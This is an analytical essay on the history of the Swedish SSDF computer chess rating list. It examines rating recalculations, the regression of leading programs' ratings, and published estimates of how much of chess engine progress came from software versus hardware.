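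The cut made in 2000 explains nearly all of this. The two Pentium entries lost somewhat more because they were new in 1995 and their ratings were still based on few games. Hiarcs 3 had played 114 games by April 1995 and 545 by 2019. Genius 3's extra 27 points are well within the margin of +54/−49 that the SSDF printed at the time.

The same list of 2019 reveals where the early part of the leader series comes from.

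| Year | Leader | Leader series | July 2019 list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1984 | Novag Super Constellation | 1631 | 1637 |
| 1985 and 1986 | Mephisto Amsterdam | 1827 | 1830 |
| 1988 | Mephisto MM 4 Turbo Kit | 1993 | 1997 |
| 1990 | Mephisto Portorose 68030 | 2138 | 2142 |
| 1993 | Mephisto Genius 2 | 2235 | 2237 |
| 1995 | MChess Pro 5 | 2306 | 2307 |
| 1999 | Chess Tiger 12 | 2594 | 2600 |
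| 2003 | Shredder 7.04 | 2791 | 2795 |
| 2006 | Rybka 1.2 | 2902 | 2907 |

From 1984 to 2006, the two never differ by more than 7 points. Ratings printed at the time could not agree this well, since Chess Tiger's printed rating at the end of 1999 was about 2700. Whoever compiled the series must have taken the early ratings from one later list. The Mephisto Amsterdam's rating also suggests this, because it is 1827 for both 1985 and 1986, although the SSDF lowered the whole list by about 20 points in 1986.

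Deep Rybka 3 led at the end of 2008, 2009 and 2010, and the series gives it a different rating each year (3238, 3232 and 3227). These must be the ratings that the SSDF printed each winter, so the series switches from recalculated to first-printed ratings at some point between 2000 and 2006. The exact year makes little difference, because the ratings of that period's leaders have barely changed since.

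So 1631 and 3586 are on roughly the same scale. Combining the lists as they were first printed would give a quite different history. The top rating would fall by more than 90 points in a year, from about 2700 in 1999 to 2607 in 2000. It would rise by only 167 points from Genius 3 in 1995 to Fritz 6 in 2000, but the two programs are 301 points apart on the 2019 list. At the list's 1984 level, the Super Constellation was rated about 1875, so the rise to 2023 would be 1,711 points, or 44 a year instead of 50.

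Recalculation has also changed the differences between old machines, as well as their overall level. The Portorose 68030 was 554 points ahead of the Super Constellation on the 1990 list, but only 505 ahead by 2019. Stronger machines lost more points between the two lists: the Portorose lost 106, the Fidelity Elite 96, the Mach III 84, the Polgar 74, the Psion 61 and the Super Constellation 57. This "squeeze", which the association had already noticed, has removed almost a tenth of the measured progress from the Super Constellation to the Portorose.

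### Chains of opponents

The 1,955-point gap between the Super Constellation and Lc0 is too large to measure in a direct match. By Elo's formula, the Super Constellation should score about one point in 77,000 games. In 164,540 games, the total the SSDF has played, it would probably score about two points.

The list connects them through other computers instead. In the 2019 match scores, Stockfish 10 on the 1800X beat Stockfish 8 on the Q6600 by 26.5–13.5, and Stockfish 8 on the Q6600 beat Hiarcs 14 on the Athlon by 34.5–5.5. Further matches link the Athlon to the K6-2, then to the Pentiums and 486s, and finally to the dedicated machines. Because the association limits the rating difference between opponents to 400 points, a chain from 1631 to 3586 needs at least five matches.

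Chance adds little uncertainty to the list's 1,955-point rise. If each of five links had a margin of ±35 points, the margin for the whole chain would be ±78, or 4% of the rise. The true margin should be smaller because thousands of chains run in parallel. An error that repeats in every link is much more serious because it doesn't average out. If games between computers stretch every rating difference by Kaufman's factor of 1.25, the rise corresponds to only 1,564 points against people.

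Some links also consist of very one-sided matches. Komodo 9.1 on the Q6600 played five programs on the Athlon.

| Opponent on the Athlon | Rating difference | Komodo's score | Expected score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hiarcs 14 | 239 | 33–7 | 31.9 |
| Naum 4 | 344 | 80–8 | 77.3 |
| Shredder 12 | 356 | 84.5–3.5 | 78.0 |
| Junior 10.1 | 471 | 44.5–3.5 | 45.0 |
| Chess Tiger 2007 | 534 | 31–0 | 29.6 |

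Komodo scored 273 points out of 295 against the Athlon programs, compared with the 262 expected from its rating. To fit these results, its rating would have to be 80 points further above theirs. The discrepancy is slightly larger than luck should produce, and Deep Rybka 3 also scored higher than expected against Athlon programs, by a similar amount. The most likely cause is Hjorth's averaging of opponents' ratings. If so, the list somewhat understates the improvement from one generation to the next, at least in games between computers.

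### Why leaders fall

New leaders have usually been lucky as well as strong, and luck inflates their ratings more when they have more close rivals. If five programs are equally strong and each rating has a standard error of 15 points (a printed margin of about ±30), the one that comes first will be rated 17 points too high on average. With ten equal programs, the leader's average error rises to 23 points.

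The part of the series printed first agrees with this calculation. For leaders up to 2018, the later ratings below come from the July 2019 list. For leaders since then, they come from the final list Sandin posted.

| Year | Leader | Rating then | Later rating | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2007 | Rybka 2.3.1 | 2935 | 2922 | −13 |
| 2008 | Deep Rybka 3 | 3238 | 3194 | −44 |
| 2011 | Deep Rybka 4 | 3216 | 3199 | −17 |
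| 2013 | Komodo 5.1 | 3241 | 3245 | +4 |
| 2014 | Komodo 7 | 3295 | 3270 | −25 |
| 2015 | Stockfish 6 | 3334 | 3327 | −7 |
| 2016 | Komodo 9.1 | 3366 | 3339 | −27 |
| 2017 | Komodo 11.01 | 3406 | 3394 | −12 |
| 2018 | Stockfish 9 | 3502 | 3493 | −9 |
| 2019 | Stockfish 10 | 3529 | 3502 | −27 |
| 2020 | Stockfish 12 | 3573 | 3547 | −26 |
| 2021 | Stockfish 13 | 3578 | 3569 | −9 |
| 2022 | Lc0 0.28.2 | 3575 | 3569 | −6 |

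Twelve of the thirteen fell, and the average change was −17 points. Bad luck does not explain all of the decline, because the upper part of the list fell slightly overall. Deep Shredder 13, for example, never led at the end of a year but lost 12 points between the two lists.

An error of 20 points is only about 1% of the rise over 39 years, but it can ruin a comparison over a few years. For example, the series shows a gain of 57 points from 2019 to 2023, while the last list has Lc0 84 points ahead of Stockfish 10.

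### Machines and programs that are missing

Deep Blue beat Kasparov 3.5–2.5 in May 1997, using 480 special chess processors to examine 200 million positions a second. Hiarcs 6, running on a 200 MHz Pentium, led the SSDF list at the end of that year. Deep Blue is not among the 384 entries on the 2019 list, and neither are Hitech and Hydra, which also beat grandmasters.

The list records what an enthusiast could run at home, not the best chess computer in the world, so milestones can appear on it late. Its leader didn't pass Kasparov's highest rating until 2006, nine years after Deep Blue had beaten him.

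Some commercial products are also missing from the list or joined it late. The SSDF had no entry for the TASC R30 in 1995 but later rated version 2.5 at 2274, 37 points above Genius 2, the leader of 1993. If that version had been available early enough, a dedicated machine might have led the list for longer than the series suggests. Houdini never appeared on the list, and its absence led to an error in at least one study.

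### Katja Grace's estimate of software progress

In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) used the Swedish ratings to help estimate how fast software improves. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI, published the report and wanted such data for the debate on whether AI systems could one day improve themselves very quickly. MIRI's *“Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains” Released* defines algorithmic progress as better performance on a fixed amount of hardware.

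Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, describe how Grace estimated software's contribution to progress in chess. She took from the literature how many rating points a doubling of computer speed added, then attributed to software all the improvement that faster hardware did not explain. Across all her domains, which also included factoring and physics simulations, she concluded that software gains were 50 to 100% as large as hardware gains, which puts software's share of the total between a third and a half.

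For chess she relied partly on the leader series, which rose fairly smoothly by 50 points a year from 1985 to 2007. Software's share of that rise depends almost entirely on two assumptions about hardware. The table gives the share under different versions of these assumptions.

| Value of a doubling in speed | Speed doubles every 18 months | Speed doubles every 24 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70 points | 7% | 30% |
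| 50 points | 33% | 50% |
| 30 points | 60% | 70% |

All six combinations are defensible for some part of the record. The SSDF's own rule was 70 points per doubling of hardware speed, but on its last platforms a doubling added only about 30. Grace knew that the gain per doubling fell as programs got stronger. She also rejected an older argument by David Levy and Monroe Newborn that faster hardware explained the whole rise from 1978 to 1989, because it attributed roughly none of the rise to software.

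A better method for the 1990s is to compare the same program's ratings on two kinds of PC. The 2019 list has 18 such pairs of ratings for PCs of that decade.

| Change of PC | Programs tested on both | Average gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 486 at 50–66 MHz to Pentium at 90 MHz | 8 | 69 |
| Pentium at 90 MHz to Pentium MMX at 200 MHz | 5 | 80 |
| Pentium MMX at 200 MHz to K6-2 at 450 MHz | 5 | 68 |

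Faster PCs thus added 220 points, give or take about 25. On the same list, Chess Tiger 12, the leader of 1999, is 363 points above Genius 2, the leader of 1993. Hardware accounts for about 60% of that rise and software for about 40%, which is within Grace's range. Between 1999 and 2021, however, hardware accounts for only about a quarter of the rise in the top rating and software for the rest, so an average for the whole record would not describe either period well.

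The 2008 jump is a good test of Grace's reasoning. The top rating rose by 303 points when Deep Rybka 3 and the Q6600 arrived together. She saw that two other rating lists, CCRL and CEGT, also jumped at about that time without changing their hardware. The average program on the Swedish list gained 120 points from the new PC, roughly the amount by which the Swedish jump exceeded the others. The remaining 183 points would then be due to Rybka.

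Her explanation was right, but in a direct comparison on the 2019 list, Rybka accounts for only 149 points and the PC for 123. The other 31 points were luck, because both leaders' ratings later fell, and Deep Rybka 3's fell further. Attributing whatever gain is left over to software therefore counts luck as part of software's contribution.

Grace also tried to break down the 120 points. From the CCRL ratings, she estimated that each doubling of the number of processors added 30 to 60 points and the change to a 64-bit system added 30, which left 0 to 30 for the doubled clock speed. She found these figures close to the forum rule of 60 points for doubling the speed and 40 for doubling the processors, but they aren't very close, because the rule gives 140 points for two doublings of the processors and one of the speed, even before adding anything for the 64-bit system.

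Her chart of archived Swedish lists from 2007 to 2012 shows little besides the jump. She noticed that the top rating fell as often as it rose, and objected that a measure of the best ability shouldn't fall, since old programs don't disappear. Noise in the leading programs' ratings explains the falls.

The same flat line led her to doubt that open-source programs had recently sped up progress. But the Swedish list did not include Houdini, the program that mattered most for her question. Elsewhere in the report she called it the top-rated program of the day and quoted its programmer, Robert Houdart, on how much it owed to open-source engines. The line also rose later, with Stockfish 8 standing 168 points above the 2013 leader on the same Q6600 PCs.

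Hernandez and Brown, who worked at OpenAI, cited Grace's conclusion as evidence that software and hardware can contribute on a similar scale. They warned that most of her estimates needed a lot of judgment and repeated her advice to treat them as optimistic, because people notice and measure the problems that are improving fast. For image recognition, they measured software progress directly, using the performance of the 2012 program AlexNet as a fixed target. By 2019, training a program to reach that target took 44 times less computation.

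### Jumps and straight lines

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* examines whether computer chess ever made a sudden leap. It converts each jump in rating into years of progress at the previous rate and looks for any worth ten years or more. It finds none between 1984 and 2018. The largest, in 2008, was worth about four years. Up to 2007 the leader's rating had risen 57 points a year, so the 303-point jump represented 5.3 years of progress, minus the one year that had actually passed.

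AI Impacts had not verified the ratings, but later ratings produce nearly the same result. The timing of the hardware upgrade is a bigger weakness. The PCs on sale got faster every year, but the SSDF kept the Athlon as its standard for seven years. About 120 of the 303 points arrived in a single year only because the testers changed platform that year. Without those points, the leap equals about two years of progress.

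The study also can't detect a leap by a machine that the SSDF never tested, such as Deep Blue. "No large jumps" is a fair conclusion about chess on home computers, but it is little evidence of what a company with a large budget could achieve.

Other people have extended the record back before 1984. Prost (2012), in *On the Impact of Information Technologies on Society*, calls progress "strikingly linear" from MacHack, rated around 1500 in the mid-1960s, to Deep Rybka 3, rated about 3200. The ratings come from a collection by Luke Muehlhauser. According to Grace, Muehlhauser took the ratings for Deep Blue, Hitech and other early machines from a book by Hans Moravec, and those for six leaders since 2000 from the SSDF list.

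This line therefore runs from expensive research machines to home PCs. The research machines' early ratings also come from different sources than the Swedish ones, and the two scales may not have the same level. If the SSDF had not made its 100-point cut in 2000, every Swedish rating on the chart would be 100 points higher. The chart would still look like a line, since 100 points are only two or three years of progress, but small bends where the two sets of ratings meet may mean little.

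Prost attributes the straight line to Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power. Each extra ply of search needs several times as much computation, and in the Belle experiment it added about 200 points, so exponential growth in speed should produce steady growth in rating. This is a plausible explanation of hardware's contribution, but it can't explain the whole rise because, like Levy and Newborn's account, it attributes none of it to better programs.

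Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, reached a similar conclusion using different data. They used games between computers and people up to 2006 and world computer championships after that. They list CCRL among their sources but not the SSDF, so their results can serve as an outside check on the SSDF list. Chess programs gained 37.6 points a year from 1957 to 2019, and each tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 points. Computing power explained 88% of the variation in ratings.

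The 242 points per tenfold increase in computing power come to 73 per doubling, almost exactly the old Swedish rule. Programs improved over the same decades as computers, so the slope of a line fitted through the data also includes gains from better software. The Swedish pairs can be used to estimate how much. From the K6-2 to the 1800X, PCs became roughly 40 to 120 times as fast for chess. The fitted line predicts a gain of 400 to 500 points for that increase, but the hardware gains of the programs that led the list add up to 260.

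Thompson and colleagues ran their own check, comparing changes in computing power with changes in rating. The effect of a tenfold increase in computing power then fell to 93 points, and computing power explained only 3% of the variation. They argue that experiments, not statistics, prove that speed causes better play, which is true but doesn't support the 88% figure.

Charts for the general public depend on the absolute level of the ratings as well as the differences between them. Our World in Data's *Chess ability of the best computers* plots ratings from 1985 to 2022 with lines for an expert human player, at 2300, and the highest-rated human ever, at 2882. In the Swedish series, the best program crosses these lines in 1995 and 2006. Without the cut to the ratings in 2000, it would have crossed them two or three years earlier.

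### Old and new programs on the same computer

The most direct way to separate the effects of software and hardware is to run an old program on a new computer and a new program on an old one. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), the AI researcher Paul Christiano offered up to $10,000 for such an experiment. He wanted to know how much progress came from better software, from bigger computers, and from adapting software to bigger computers.

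Christiano proposed two matches between an old program and a new one, and suggested using the Fritz that won the 1995 world championship and a recent Stockfish. In the first match, the old program would run on its original hardware, and the tester would slow the new one down until the two were equal. In the second, the new program would run on modern hardware, and the tester would speed the old one up until it played as well as the new one.

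The two matches can give very different results. In a hypothetical example from Christiano, the new program might need 1% of the old hardware, while the old program might need 10,000 times the new hardware. Software progress would equal a 100-fold gain in hardware speed in one match and a 10,000-fold gain in the other. If hardware had become 1,000 times faster in the meantime, software would account for 40% of the combined progress, counted in doublings, at the old level of play and 57% at the new one.

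This is because programmers write for the computers they have. An old program may be unable to use several processor cores or a large memory, and may gain little from searching far deeper than its author expected. A new program may need more memory than an old computer has, and any neural network it uses may run too slowly to be useful. The two matches measure different things, so neither gives the true share.

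Michael Hippke had already done something close to the first experiment in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), which estimated how well Stockfish 8 would play at the speed of older PCs. At the speed of a 1997 PC, it reached Kasparov's level, which ordinary PC programs did not reach until about 2006, so better software was worth about ten years of hardware. An earlier version of the paper found 15 years because it compared the computers by published processor speeds instead of measured positions per second. Thompson and colleagues still quote the older result, that a 486 from 1994 would have been enough to reach Kasparov's level.

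In the discussion under Christiano's proposal, Hippke guessed that software had provided about 70% of the gains over the past 25 years. Hippke based this on Stockfish, which had gained 700 points in eight years at constant speed, compared with about 375 from faster computers. The 700 points came from games between versions of Stockfish, and such games exaggerate progress. Hippke (2021), in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, found that Stockfish 13 was 631 points better than Stockfish 3 in the developers' own tests but only 379 points better on the CCRL list.

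The Swedish ratings support the lower figure. On the 2019 list, Stockfish 9 is 242 points above Stockfish 3 on the Q6600, and Stockfish 10 is 36 above Stockfish 9 on the 1800X. On the last list, Stockfish 13 is 67 above Stockfish 10. These gains from software alone total 345 points, with a margin of about 70. With 379 points for software instead of 700, Hippke's split would be about half and half. But the 375 points for hardware assume 70 points per doubling, more than twice what the SSDF found on its last platform. With 30 points per doubling, software's share rises to 70%.

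A forum estimate for a later period measures progress at the modern level. *Software vs hardware* (Jouni, 2022) quotes Vondele of the Stockfish project as saying that an analysis of similar strength would have taken 4,000 times as long in 2010, with a top processor and Stockfish 2, as in 2022. Vondele attributed a factor of 400 to software and 10 to hardware, which makes software's share 72% when counted in doublings. The estimate is second-hand and rough, and by Christiano's reasoning it should be higher than one measured with a slowed-down modern program.

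The SSDF's volunteers ran small versions of these experiments without planning to. Chess Tiger 11.8 reached 2388 on an old 90 MHz Pentium, 81 points more than the 1995 leader on the same kind of PC. The 2019 list includes ratings for both an older and a newer program on each of two processors, the Athlon and the later Q6600.

| Program | Athlon | Q6600 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deep Fritz 8 | 2781 | 2900 |
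| Hiarcs 14 | 3100 | 3188 |

The newer program on the newer PC is rated 407 points above the older program on the older PC. Software provided 319 of these points (78%) if we compare the programs on the Athlon, and 288 (71%) if we compare them on the Q6600. The two estimates agree within their margins of error, so a single change of platform is too small to reveal the effect that Christiano described. The programs also used their usual opening books, which he wanted to remove because modern authors can prepare them with far more computing power than earlier authors had.
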